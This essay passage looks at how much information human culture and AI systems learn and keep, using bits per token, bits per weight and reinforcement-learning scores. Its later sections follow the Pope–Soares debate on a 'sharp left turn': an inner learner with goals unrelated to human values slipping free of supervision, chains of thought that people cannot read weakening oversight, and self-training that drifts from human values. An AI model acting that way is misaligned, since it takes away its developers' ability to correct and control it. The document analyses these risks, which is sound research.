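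Colagè and d'Errico also tried to date when transmission improved. They took 103 cultural traits from the Palaeolithic, the period of the earliest stone tools, and judged what kind of learning each would need to survive from one generation to the next. They concluded that by at least 600,000 years ago people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and speech together. They put the tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

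The earlier date matches the rise in tool complexity, but the match can't show that better teaching came first, because the dates for teaching are inferred from the complexity of the traits themselves. Colagè and d'Errico describe the two as evolving together, with new traits requiring better transmission, which in turn allowed more new traits. Their account is closer to the compounding model than to a single breakthrough in either copying or invention.

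### The size of the surge and its timing

The ratio explains the size of the surge better than any of the other quantities does, because a faster learner accumulates more once learning starts to last. A culture that gained 100,000 bits per generation for 10,000 years, or 400 generations, and lost none would end up with 40 million bits. Over the same period, selection would add 400 bits at one bit per generation, or 240,000 at its theoretical ceiling.

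A general learner with the same abilities but a much slower brain would not have reached the same point. If it learned 100,000 times more slowly than we do, it would retain about 10,000 bits in a lifetime, enough for the meanings of some 33 words. At a hundredth of our speed, it would retain 10 million bits, less than the 12.5 million needed for one language. Learning speed therefore limits how much a species can pass on as well as how much it can discover, since every child has to learn what earlier generations knew before adding to it. Such a species would still forget most of each advance even if it had unlimited time.

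Human capability depended on how many bits a brain can learn in a lifetime, not on how many times that exceeds the bits selection writes into the genome per generation. If selection had written 600 bits per generation instead of one, people could have built the same culture on the same schedule, though the surge would have looked less extraordinary beside genetic change. The ratio measures how far culture could get ahead of the genome.

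The ratio does not explain when human capability surged. Tool complexity took off around 600,000 years ago, long after the ratio had become large, and farming came only in the last 12,000 years or so. To explain those dates, we need to know when copying, invention or population crossed a threshold, and that threshold differs between the simulations depending on their assumptions.

Part of the timing may not need a biological cause. *Game-Changing Innovations* simulated populations in which some inventions let the land support more people, who then invent more. Culture could stay level for a long time and then jump, with no change in anyone's brain. Two runs with identical settings produced quite different histories, so the date of a particular jump could depend a lot on luck. But farming arose independently in several regions within a few thousand years, which would be unlikely by luck alone.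 A shared cause, such as the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age, may have brought many separate communities to the point of farming at about the same time.

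## How much does an AI system learn in training, and how much afterwards?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, stores what it learns in the weights of its network and in its context. Training adjusts the weights, which persist from one use to the next. The context is the text and other data available to the model during use, and most systems discard it when the session ends. A large model's weights can hold thousands of times as many bits as its context, but they record any particular text much less exactly.

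### Training on text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in his essay *bits per sample*. An untrained model reads "The sky is" and gives "blue" a probability of 0.001%. The next token is "blue", so the surprise is log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Gradient descent then adjusts all the weights slightly to make "blue" more likely.

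Each token therefore supplies its own correction, as in the guessing game where someone marks every digit. The corrections carry less information as the model improves. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model that distinguishes 100,000 tokens can gain at most about 16 bits from each one. Once it knows how common each token is, the maximum falls to about 11 bits, and for most of training it is about 3. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, puts the usual figure at about 1 bit per token.

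Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. At 1 to 3 bits each, the inflow was 15 to 45 trillion bits.

### Bits per weight

Computers usually store each weight as 16 or 32 binary digits, but that only determines how much space the file takes up. To find out how much a model can remember, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random text:

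1. They drew sequences of 64 tokens at random from a list of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so each sequence takes 704.
2. They trained a model on a set of these sequences for a million steps.
3. They calculated how far the model's predictions could compress each sequence. If the trained model gives a sequence the probability *p*, the sequence compresses to −log₂ *p* bits. One that shrinks from 704 bits to 100 shows that the model has stored 604 bits about it.
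4. They added up the savings and repeated the experiment with larger sets until the total stopped growing.

The text had to be random because a model that knows English can compress an English sentence it has never seen. No rule predicts a random sequence, so a model can compress one only if it has memorized it.

The amount the model could memorize levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the file size increased the amount memorized by only 9%.

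At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because the models in the experiment had at most about 20 million weights. The 3.6 bits are also a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best weights.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range in earlier work at 2 to 4 bits per weight. The lower end comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on invented facts. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-text experiment on a model with 2.2 million weights. They measured 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, so short runs understate the capacity.

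*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports the lowest capacity, about 0.785 bits per weight, for small networks trained to memorise random answers to arithmetic questions. The networks had only two layers, and each example tested a single answer instead of a whole sequence, so the figure may be a poor guide to large language models. It does show that capacity per weight is not the same for every network and task.

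| Experiment | Bits per weight | Capacity of a 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers (Song and Ye) | 0.785 | 55 billion bits |
| Invented facts (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 140 billion bits |
| Random text (Morris and colleagues) | 3.5 to 3.8 | 250 to 270 billion bits |
| Random text, full training (Tan and colleagues) | 3.95 | 280 billion bits |

Even the highest of these capacities is less than 2% of the 15 to 45 trillion bits that came in during pretraining. Ord made a similar comparison and got a much closer match. He assumed that GPT-4 had about a trillion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which gave 3 bits of capacity per token, the same as his estimate of what each token supplies. However, he counted about 30 bits per weight, which is the space each weight takes up in the model's file. At 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-4 could hold only 0.36 bits per token.

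A model can still do well on text it has not memorised, because a rule often takes fewer bits than the cases it covers. Song and Ye also trained their networks on division with numbers that wrap around at a prime, as hours wrap around at 12. With the prime 113, the training set had 6,328 problems, and memorising the answers would take about 43,000 bits. Some networks whose estimated capacity was slightly below that still answered nearly every problem correctly, including ones they had not seen, so they must have found something more compact than a list of answers.

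Morris and colleagues saw a similar change with ordinary text. Their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on more text than that, they memorised less about each passage and predicted unseen text better. One theory is that a full model has to reuse the same bits for many passages, which pushes it to learn general patterns.

### One bit per attempt

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem, and a checker scores the result. The training program then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The score is often just pass or fail, much as an animal's life contributes a single number to natural selection, its count of offspring.

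Thinking Machines Lab argues that each attempt supplies at most about one bit of new information about the task. Suppose a model writes a 5,000-token solution. The change to its weights is the product of a direction, which would make that solution more likely, and an adjusted score, which sets the size of the change and whether to move along the direction or against it. The program can calculate the direction from the model and its solution, without knowing whether the solution was correct. Only the score adds new information about the task, and a pass or a fail contains at most one bit.

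In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. That comes to about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, which could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a small number of weights should be able to store them. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. For a model with 8 billion weights, the smallest adapter had 3 million, and reinforcement learning worked as well with it as with training the whole model. This fits the one-bit argument, although the test did not measure how many bits the adapter stored.

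In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) steered a model with 7.6 billion weights by training only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. Reinforcement learning on these numbers raised the model's score on school maths problems from 76% to 91%, and the same method with 120 numbers raised it to 95%. When the team instead trained the 13 numbers to imitate correct solutions, the score reached only 83%.

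208 bits are too few to describe how to solve maths problems, so nearly all of that ability must already have been in the frozen weights. The team acknowledges that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

### When the model rarely succeeds

Patel compares training on right answers with training on pass-or-fail scores, using the model's pass rate *p*. Seeing the right answer supplies −log₂ *p* bits, and a pass-or-fail score supplies at most *h*(*p*) bits, where *h* is the function in Watkins's formula for fruit flies. A score can supply a full bit only if the model passes about half the time. If it almost always fails, one more failure supplies little information.

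| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Most bits from a score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

On average, the right answer is at least as informative as a pass-or-fail score, because anyone who learns the answer also learns whether their own guess was correct. The two are equally informative when a question has only two possible answers, since a pass or a fail then reveals the right one. The last row seems to favour scores because the columns average over different outcomes.

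The top rows are correct, and they explain why developers use reinforcement learning late in training. An untrained model that had to complete "The sky is" by trial and error might try "halcyon", then "serendipity", and need around 100,000 guesses. Patel also suggests that this is why programs that learn games such as Go do well by playing against themselves, since the opponent is always about equally good and the program wins about half its games.

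Models gain less information per token on longer tasks. Ord estimates that reasoning models of the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so they gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a person an hour or two, a model might write a million tokens to gain one bit. He concludes that reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

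### Why so few bits can do so much

Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced large gains in mathematics and programming. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is because a score carries information only about the task, while most of what a model learns in pretraining, such as the exact wording of someone's online comment, is irrelevant to any particular task. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it a correction at every token, yet according to the essay this works less well than scoring the attempts.

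The essay presents this explanation as speculative and offers no measurements, but the experiment with 13 numbers supports it. Imitation has to fit every detail of a solution, including its phrasing, and 13 numbers cannot hold that much information. According to the essay, scores also carry so few bits that they can move a model only a short way from where pretraining left it, and could not teach it a language from scratch.

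Ord warns that his ratio may matter less than it appears, because some bits are worth far more than others. He suspects the shortage results in a lack of breadth. Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, whereas reinforcement learning mostly improves the skills that developers choose to train.

Other researchers disputed the one-bit figure itself, and *sft v rl* (2025) collects some of their replies. Rishabh Agarwal argued that a pass should count for more when it confirms a rare solution. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the success provides about 20 bits, but the model has to make about a million attempts to get it. Together, those attempts provide about 21 bits, so the average stays far below one bit per attempt. Susan Zhang pointed out that the limit applies only to a single pass-or-fail score at the end. Scoring each step would provide more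 information.

Tan and colleagues tested the argument directly by training the same adapter in two ways on 2,000 addition problems, once by showing it the correct answers and once by scoring its own attempts. Both versions got about 94% or 95% of new problems right, up from 77%. To measure memorisation, they compared the accuracy of each version's predictions for the answers it had trained on and for unseen ones, correcting for differences in difficulty. The version trained on correct answers had stored about 193 bits specific to its training problems, compared with about 57 for the version trained on scores.

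Over three rounds with eight attempts per problem, the scores could have supplied up to 48,000 bits. The figure of 57 bits excludes anything the adapter learned about addition in general, but it shows how far actual learning can fall below the maximum.

In a second test, the team hid secrets in the training data, such as a two-digit code for a fictitious user. Training on the answers stored 92% of the bits in these codes. Training on scores stored none, because the model seldom guessed a code correctly. It never guessed any of the eight-digit secrets, so it was never rewarded for them. The one-bit limit therefore matters most for facts that a model would not guess by itself. In the addition test, the model produced most of the answers anyway, so scores could reinforce them.

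### Feedback in words

Evaluating an AI system's attempt at a task often yields much more information than whether it passed. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of research agents, AI systems that work on a question for 5 to 30 minutes. Each run leaves a detailed log of what the agent did and where it went wrong, but reinforcement learning reduces all of it to one number.

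Several papers from 2026 try to use the rest. The method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) works as follows:

1. The model writes a program, which crashes and produces an error message.
2. The model reads the message together with the task. It now predicts different tokens from those it predicted without the message.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model makes the improved predictions even when there is no message.

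This corrects the model at every token without anyone having to supply the right answer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the model reads the feedback, tries again, and then learns to produce the better answer on the first attempt.

The argument about scores also limits how much these methods can teach a model. The model calculates its improved predictions from its own weights and the message, so only the message adds new information. An error message of 50 tokens contains perhaps 50 to 150 bits, at the usual 1 to 3 bits per token. That is much more than one bit, but far less than the thousands of corrections suggest. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the method relies on the model's existing ability to interpret the feedback. A model that doesn't understand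 an error message cannot learn much from it this way.

### Working memory

The model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so anything it learns then comes from its context. For each token it processes, it computes a set of numbers and stores them for later steps to use. This store, called the key-value (KV) cache, serves as the model's working memory.

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel compared this working memory with the weights. Karpathy is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights learned from 15 trillion tokens, which according to Patel leaves 0.07 bits in the weights for every training token. The working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for every token in the context, 35 million times as much. Patel wondered whether this could explain why models seem more intelligent when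 they work with material in their context than when they rely on what they learned in training.

Both figures are correct as measures of storage space. Seventy billion weights of 16 bits each come to 1.1 trillion bits, and dividing by 15 trillion tokens gives 0.07 bits per token. The 320 kilobytes hold about 164,000 numbers of 16 bits each, spread over the model's 80 layers.

But storage space is a poor measure of information, especially for working memory. Llama 3 calculates every number in its working memory from the tokens and its weights, so its working memory can't hold more information about the context than the tokens do. The model distinguishes about 128,000 tokens, so each token in the context carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000).

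Suppose a translator looks up one word in a dictionary and copies out the whole entry. The notes may run to a page, but only the choice of word is new, because the rest was already in the dictionary.

The storage figure overstates the information in working memory by a factor of about 150,000. It overstates the information in the weights by only about 4, since a 16-digit weight holds about 3.6 bits. With both corrections, the ratio falls from 35 million to about 1,000:

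| What we count | Weights, per training token | Working memory, per context token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage space | 0.07 bits | 2.6 million bits | 35 million |
| Information, at most | 0.017 bits | 17 bits | 1,000 |
| Information in typical text | 0.017 bits | 1 to 3 bits | 60 to 180 |

Even the corrected ratio doesn't mean that models learn 1,000 times better from context than from training, because the 0.017 bits per token is the model's fixed capacity divided by the number of training tokens. If Meta had trained the same model on a hundredth of the text, the weights could have held up to 1.7 bits per token. Large collections of text also contain a lot of repetition, and a model learns almost nothing from the millionth copy of a common phrase.

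The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, attributed the contrast to how much a model gains from each example and to differences in how people train and use models. He did not think learning during use was a separate kind of ability.

Karpathy agreed with Patel that the difference matters, but he explained it by how easily the model can access the information. He compared what a model knows from training to a hazy recollection of a book read a year ago, and the context to working memory. A model's answer about a book from its training data is often roughly right, but it is much better if you paste in the chapter.

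The calculations in working memory are also useful in themselves. If a user asks a model for the prime factors of a long number, the answer adds no bits, because the number already determines its factors, but finding them may take a great deal of computation. Counting bits measures what the context specifies, but not the value of working out its consequences.

Karpathy suggested that some of this work may resemble training. He recalled research in which a network read pairs of numbers that lay on a line, then predicted the next value as if it had fitted the line step by step. The researchers also showed that they could set a network's weights by hand so that it carried out such a procedure as it read the examples. Karpathy said that nobody knows whether language models do this in general.

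### A million tokens against 70 billion weights

If a model with 70 billion weights accepts a context of a million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels, that context holds at most 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the weights can hold up to 250 billion bits, about 15,000 times as much. Ordinary text carries only 1 to 3 bits per token, which raises the ratio to roughly 80,000 to 250,000.

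The working memory for that context would take up about 330 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes needed to store the weights at 16 bits each. So a long context can take up more memory than the weights while containing very little of the information.

If a service ran 100,000 sessions of this length in a day, the model would take in up to 1.7 trillion bits, almost seven times what its weights can hold. The weights would stay the same unless the developer trained the model again.

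### What can outlast a session

In the same interview, Karpathy said one reason AI systems could not yet replace an employee was that people could not tell a model something and expect it to remember. Developers have three main ways to make information last: saving text, training on records of past use, and changing the weights while the model works.

The simplest is a memory file. The model writes notes during a session, and the software puts them into the context of later sessions. The notes do not fade, and they leave the weights unchanged. But they take up space in every context where the model uses them, so developers have a reason to keep them short. If a model condenses a million-token session into 2,000 tokens of notes, it keeps at most 34,000 bits, or 0.2% of the session's maximum. Later sessions then depend on how well the model chose what to write down.

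Training on past use can keep much more information. Tan and colleagues found that adapters store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight on a small model. They estimate that a typical 40-million-weight adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 80 million bits, enough to memorise 27 to 80 million tokens of ordinary text at 1 to 3 bits per token. Adapters of the same size stored 1.5 times as much when attached to the layers that process each token separately as when attached to the layers that combine information from different tokens.

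In practice, room is often not the limit. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on eight-digit secrets worth 26.4 bits each, the amount it stored depended on how often each secret appeared in the data:

| Times the secret appeared | Bits stored, out of 26.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 23.8 |

The 36 secrets totaled less than 1,000 bits, and the adapter had room for millions. Yet the model learned only a sixth of the bits in a number that appeared once in the data, even though training went through the data three times. A model can usually repeat the same number exactly after reading it once in its context. Developers who want a model to remember a customer's account number from one conversation would therefore do better to save it in a note than to train the model on it.

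Memorising more of each record also makes private data easier to expose. Developers often share adapters as separate files, and Tan and colleagues warn that an adapter trained on clinical notes or customer conversations could reveal them. Training on scores reduces this risk because it stores little that the model would not have produced anyway, but for the same reason it is a poor way to teach new facts.

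Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can also make the model forget. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with one subject can damage another. Once pretraining has filled the network's capacity, storing something new probably also means overwriting something old, as with synapses. In their review of earlier work, Morris and colleagues report that adapters can reduce forgetting and that reinforcement learning causes less of it than training on correct answers. Both methods change the model less, so they may reduce forgetting partly because they also teach the model less.

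Thinking Machines Lab found that when the training data exceeded an adapter's capacity, the adapter kept improving, but more slowly than a model whose weights could all change. If a company updated an adapter every night with the day's conversations, the adapter might therefore learn less from each new batch long before it stopped learning altogether.

The third approach, often called test-time training, changes the weights while the model works on a task. The self-distillation method can do this on a single question. The model tries to answer, adjusts its weights slightly based on the feedback, and tries again. On difficult problems with pass-or-fail scores, it was as likely to find a solution as a model that simply made many attempts or carried on a long conversation about the problem, and it needed a third as many attempts.

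That result measures how quickly the model solves the current question, not what it retains for later ones. The gain disappears if the developer then restores the original weights, just as a context is lost when a conversation ends. If the developer keeps the new weights, they affect every later answer, and the changes from thousands of questions could interfere with one another or with what the model learned in pretraining.

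## Does AI development contain a gap like the one between selection and brains?

When a session ends, most AI systems lose what they learned in it, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies. Pope nevertheless argued that AI development has no gap like the one that human culture bridged. He thought that almost all AI learning takes place in training, and that developers keep the result as weights they can copy exactly.

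### Three conditions for a repeat

Pope listed what a developer would have to do to repeat the human surge by the same mechanism:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner learner whose own goals make no mention of human values.
2. Give it about a billion times as much optimisation (work spent on improving something) as the outer process that shapes it.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or corrections from the outer process.

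The human brain fits most of this description. Its drives respond to hunger and pain, not to the number of descendants. By Pope's count, it makes 1.2 billion updates for each one that selection makes, and selection doesn't correct a person who picks up a habit that leads to fewer children. Pope thinks no sensible developer would copy this arrangement, even one who cared only about capability, because it wastes so much computation.

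Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objected to every item. He argued that an inner learner could arise by accident, that it would only need to be better than the outer process at the tasks that matter, not a billion times better, and that supervision would only have to be too weak, not absent. He noted that selection still supervises culture, since groups whose customs discourage having children tend to stay small, but that its control loosened as culture sped up.

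Pope replied that his list covers only a surge in AI capabilities with the same cause as the human one, which is what he originally wrote. His conclusion is therefore narrower than it first sounds, and he accepts that AI capabilities could rise very quickly for other reasons.

Pope's evidence that large inner loops bring little benefit comes from meta-learning, in which a network learns how to learn. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, the outer loop adjusts a network's starting weights, and the inner loop trains the network briefly on each new task from those weights. Pope says the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. A later paper, *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, removed almost all, or even all, of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance. The starting weights apparently already contained most of what the tasks required.

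Those tasks were small and had short inner loops, so the result is weak evidence about a learner that runs for weeks. Midler and Vazquez did produce much faster learners by selecting networks on how well they performed after training, but this took 40 million passes through the data. That supports Pope's view that such methods are an inefficient way to gain capability.

### Where the computing power goes

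Pope also doubted that OpenAI used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used in the final training run. OpenAI had reported that it could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 of the computation. Even at 1/1,000, it would take a thousand trial runs to equal the final run.

Newer estimates suggest the opposite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared OpenAI's total spending on computing in 2024 with the likely cost of training the models it released. It found that most of the computing for research and development went to other things, such as scaling experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and basic research. In January 2026 two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending as they prepared to sell shares. Epoch AI found that final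 training runs took only a minority of the total at all three companies.

Pope's claim no longer holds as a general description of AI laboratories, though it may have been right about GPT-4. Epoch AI's figures cover all of a company's research, including work on models it never releases. They also count trial runs before a final run as experiments, and they depend on press reports of spending.

The experiments resemble evolution more closely than Pope allowed. In a typical one, researchers train a model, score it, and never use it again. They keep only a conclusion, such as which of two settings worked better. That provides about one bit of information if each setting was equally likely to win. Most research computing now goes into models that are used only for experiments.

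But recovering that computation would not produce a surge as large as the human one. Much of what those discarded models learned came from text that the final model would read anyway. If a final run takes only a tenth of a laboratory's research computing, putting everything into that run would make it ten times larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more training computation for each numbered generation of GPT, so a tenfold increase is half a generation's growth on a logarithmic scale. Pope estimated a factor of 100,000 for human culture.

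He used the same growth to argue that developers lose little by training each model from scratch. If every model uses 100 times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 1% as much as the newest. The argument fails when growth pauses. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5, so if GPT-5 could have built on GPT-4.5's computation, its total would have more than doubled, which is still far less than a factor of 100,000.

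### One score for a million tokens

Reasoning models, which became common after Pope wrote, come closer to meeting his conditions. During reinforcement learning, such a model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and gets a single score for all of it, even when it writes a million tokens. Some readers of Pope's essay have asked whether this already counts as an inner learner without supervision.

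Training an AI differs from the evolution of brains in two important ways. Training adjusts the same weights that produced the chain of thought, so the next attempt builds on the last one, whereas a child's brain has to start again. Developers can also score the chain of thought itself, while selection cannot write an animal's observations into its descendants' DNA. The second difference depends on developers' choices. If they score only the answers, or if models come to reason in a form people can't read, training has less control over the reasoning.

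### Use that leaves nothing behind

Ordinary use is the most obvious candidate for a fast loop whose results are lost. In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported that its APIs, which software uses to send text to a model, were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (relayed in O'Shei (2026), *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*). That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens in a 30-day month. At that rate, the APIs handle more tokens every eight hours than the 15 trillion in Llama 3's training text.

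A single model can account for a lot of this traffic. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched in November 2026, processed more than 100 trillion tokens in two weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens*. That is nearly seven times Llama 3's training text. Newer models may have trained on much more text than Llama 3 did, but Google's monthly traffic would still be nine times larger than a collection ten times the size of Llama 3's.

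A model learns nothing from most of those tokens. O'Shei notes that a significant part of the traffic comes from Google's own Search and Workspace products, where the model handles routine requests. Software also tends to resend the whole conversation with every new message. A conversation of 20 exchanges of 500 tokens each contains 10,000 tokens, but the model processes 105,000.

If only 1% of the traffic were new and worth learning, that would still be 14 trillion tokens a month, almost as much as Llama 3's whole training set. At 1 to 3 bits per token, it would contain 14 to 42 trillion bits. A model with a trillion weights could hold about 3.6 trillion bits, so it could not memorise even this fraction. Its gains would be limited by its ability to find general lessons in the text.

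Feedback may be the more valuable part of what providers lose. If an average session takes 10,000 tokens, Google's traffic is about 140 billion sessions a month. If just 1% of them ended with a clear sign of success or failure, such as a program that ran or crashed, a month of use would provide about 260 times as many scored attempts as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Some of the scores would be unreliable, and many of the attempts would be redundant.

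Not all of this disappears, because developers can train later models on records of use. They have reasons to be careful, including privacy and data poisoning, in which users deliberately feed a model false information. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, Jan Kulveit cited a model's forgetting between chats as a sign that AI learning is still very inefficient compared with human learning.

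He is right that results disappear, but this gap is much smaller than the one in Pope's account of evolution. Google processes about 90 times as many tokens each month as Llama 3's training text contained, or about 1,100 times as many in a year. The brain made over a billion times as many updates as selection, before allowing for what people forget. The AI figure also overstates the gap, because a model in use isn't corrected after each token the way it is in pretraining.

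### Copies that pool what they learn

Dwarkesh Patel argues that an AI that could learn on the job might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even if nobody improved its algorithms any further. Copies of the same model could do many different jobs at once and pool what they learned, which people can't do.

Landauer estimated that people retain about one bit per second. At that rate, a copy of an AI model running around the clock would retain about 86,000 bits a day. Ten thousand copies would together retain about 860 million bits a day, close to what one person retains over a lifetime. Many would learn the same things, but even if only 1% of what they retained were new to the group, the copies would collect a lifetime's worth in under four months.

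The calculation assumes that the copies learn as well from experience as people do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that is where current systems fall short. In his reply to Patel he named two weaknesses:

- AI systems are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well, especially once training starts to reward them for passing their own judgement.
- They learn less from each example. A person may change a habit after one remark from a colleague, while reinforcement learning may need many attempts to make the same change.

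Greenblatt considers both to be differences of degree that developers are reducing. He thinks companies could already update a model's weights continuously while customers use it, but that doing so is awkward and has little benefit for now.

Greenblatt also calculated what would happen if the weaknesses went away. A human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ calculations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, or over 3,000 lifetimes. A system that learned as much as a person does from the same computation would be vastly superhuman as soon as someone trained it. He expects AI systems to automate AI research before they can learn that efficiently, since they can make up for poor learning with far more data and computation.

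AI models do lose experience, but saving it would not be enough to put it to use. In the small model of culture, keeping more of the stock of knowledge helps only if each generation adds something useful, and current AI models add little per session.

### Learning without new data

Steven Byrnes expects the jump to come from autonomous learning, in which a system's permanent knowledge keeps improving the longer it runs, without new data from outside. His example is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess and other board games within days by playing against itself. He argues that if the same kind of learning worked reliably in a language model, the advance would not be limited to one subject. It would also be separate from larger training runs and automated AI research, since human capability surged without much change in the brain.

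Pope answered that a system can teach itself only where it is better at judging answers than at producing them. The model would write many answers, a checker (a person, a program or another copy of the model) would score them, and the developer would train the next model on the best ones and repeat. The gains stop when a high score no longer means a good answer. Scores stay reliable in chess because the rules always determine the winner, and in mathematics because programs can check proofs, but most subjects have no such checker. Pope added that the world would look extremely different if we had an easy way to test which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better.

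In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes objects that people built all of mathematics without proof-checking programs. They relied on what he calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which improves with practice. People also use discernment to choose which experiments are worth doing. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, so the number of new data sets an AI had collected would be a poor measure of how far it had gone beyond human knowledge.

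Byrnes grants that language models have some discernment. In his view, though, the public models of January 2025 lacked a way to accumulate its results. A scientist who finds a mistake changes her mind permanently, and later textbooks leave the mistake out, but a model's corrections to its own reasoning normally last only as long as its context.

Another commenter on Pope's essay doubted that autonomous learning would cause a jump. He argued that if it is less efficient than predicting text, developers will keep training models to predict text until the data run out. A sudden leap would require someone to find an excellent method before anyone found a fairly good one. He guessed that learning without human text might take less than 100 times as much computation as learning from it, and perhaps only about five times as much.

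Byrnes replied by comparing two ways to spend a week looking for a good AI experiment. One is to read randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one word per second, and the other is to follow whatever seems promising and reread anything confusing. Almost anyone would learn more the second way. The other participant agreed that people would, but thought that current AI systems would still gain most from predicting text. The example shows that choosing what to study can be far more efficient, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to get this efficiency from today's networks.

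AlphaZero shows that very fast improvement is possible where results can be checked perfectly. For law, business or strategy, people are the only precedent. Byrnes himself would bet on a transition that is "more gradual than literally a single run", lasting perhaps a couple of years.

### AI systems that do AI research

The third candidate is AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) describes what he calls almost the default story of AI progress. In this story, each generation of models is better than the last at building its successor, so fully automating AI research could lead to exponential growth in capabilities, with superintelligence soon after.

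This loop differs from the others because its results last. The agent forgets, but its code, measurements and trained models remain for the next agent to use, so there is no store of lost learning to draw on. In the small model of culture, AI research would act mainly by increasing the number of new ideas that each existing idea leads to, which can turn slow growth into compounding growth without any gap in speed beforehand.

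Pope listed automated research as one of two plausible causes of a fast takeoff, a rapid rise in AI capabilities. He expected a sharp upward bend at about the time when AI systems contribute more than people do. He thought it would be less abrupt than the human surge, because no new process several orders of magnitude faster than the old one would suddenly begin. Mowshowitz questioned this, because a system that matched a human researcher would also run faster and in many copies, which he thought could speed up development by orders of magnitude.

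The time that experiments take limits how much that speed would matter. A commenter on Pope's essay imagined a person who takes a week to choose an experiment, with a 50% chance that it succeeds, and an AI that takes an hour and has a 75% chance. If the experiment runs for three weeks, the AI achieves about twice as many successes per day. Faster thinking accounts for a factor of 1.33, and better choices account for a factor of 1.5.

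Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this limit applies to real laboratories, since experiments already use most of their research computing and AI systems doing research would need the same chips. Laboratories could still get more from each chip by making better choices, and chips are becoming more plentiful. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Available computing has also grown faster than training runs, so laboratories could enlarge those runs quickly.

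Pope's other cause of a fast takeoff is an AI that collects or writes its own training data, for example by running a rapid cycle of biology experiments. Mowshowitz compared this to people creating teaching material for their children, the mechanism Pope had used to explain the human surge. Pope accepted a moderate similarity here but only a low one for automated research. He also considered an AI producing its own training data riskier than automated research, because repeated training on its own output could move a system away from human values.

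### Is the human surge evidence at all?

These candidates reflect a disagreement about what one case can show. Soares treats the human surge as evidence that learning systems in general tend to produce sudden gains. Pope says his mechanism would have produced the surge whether or not such a tendency exists, so the surge is not evidence for or against the tendency.

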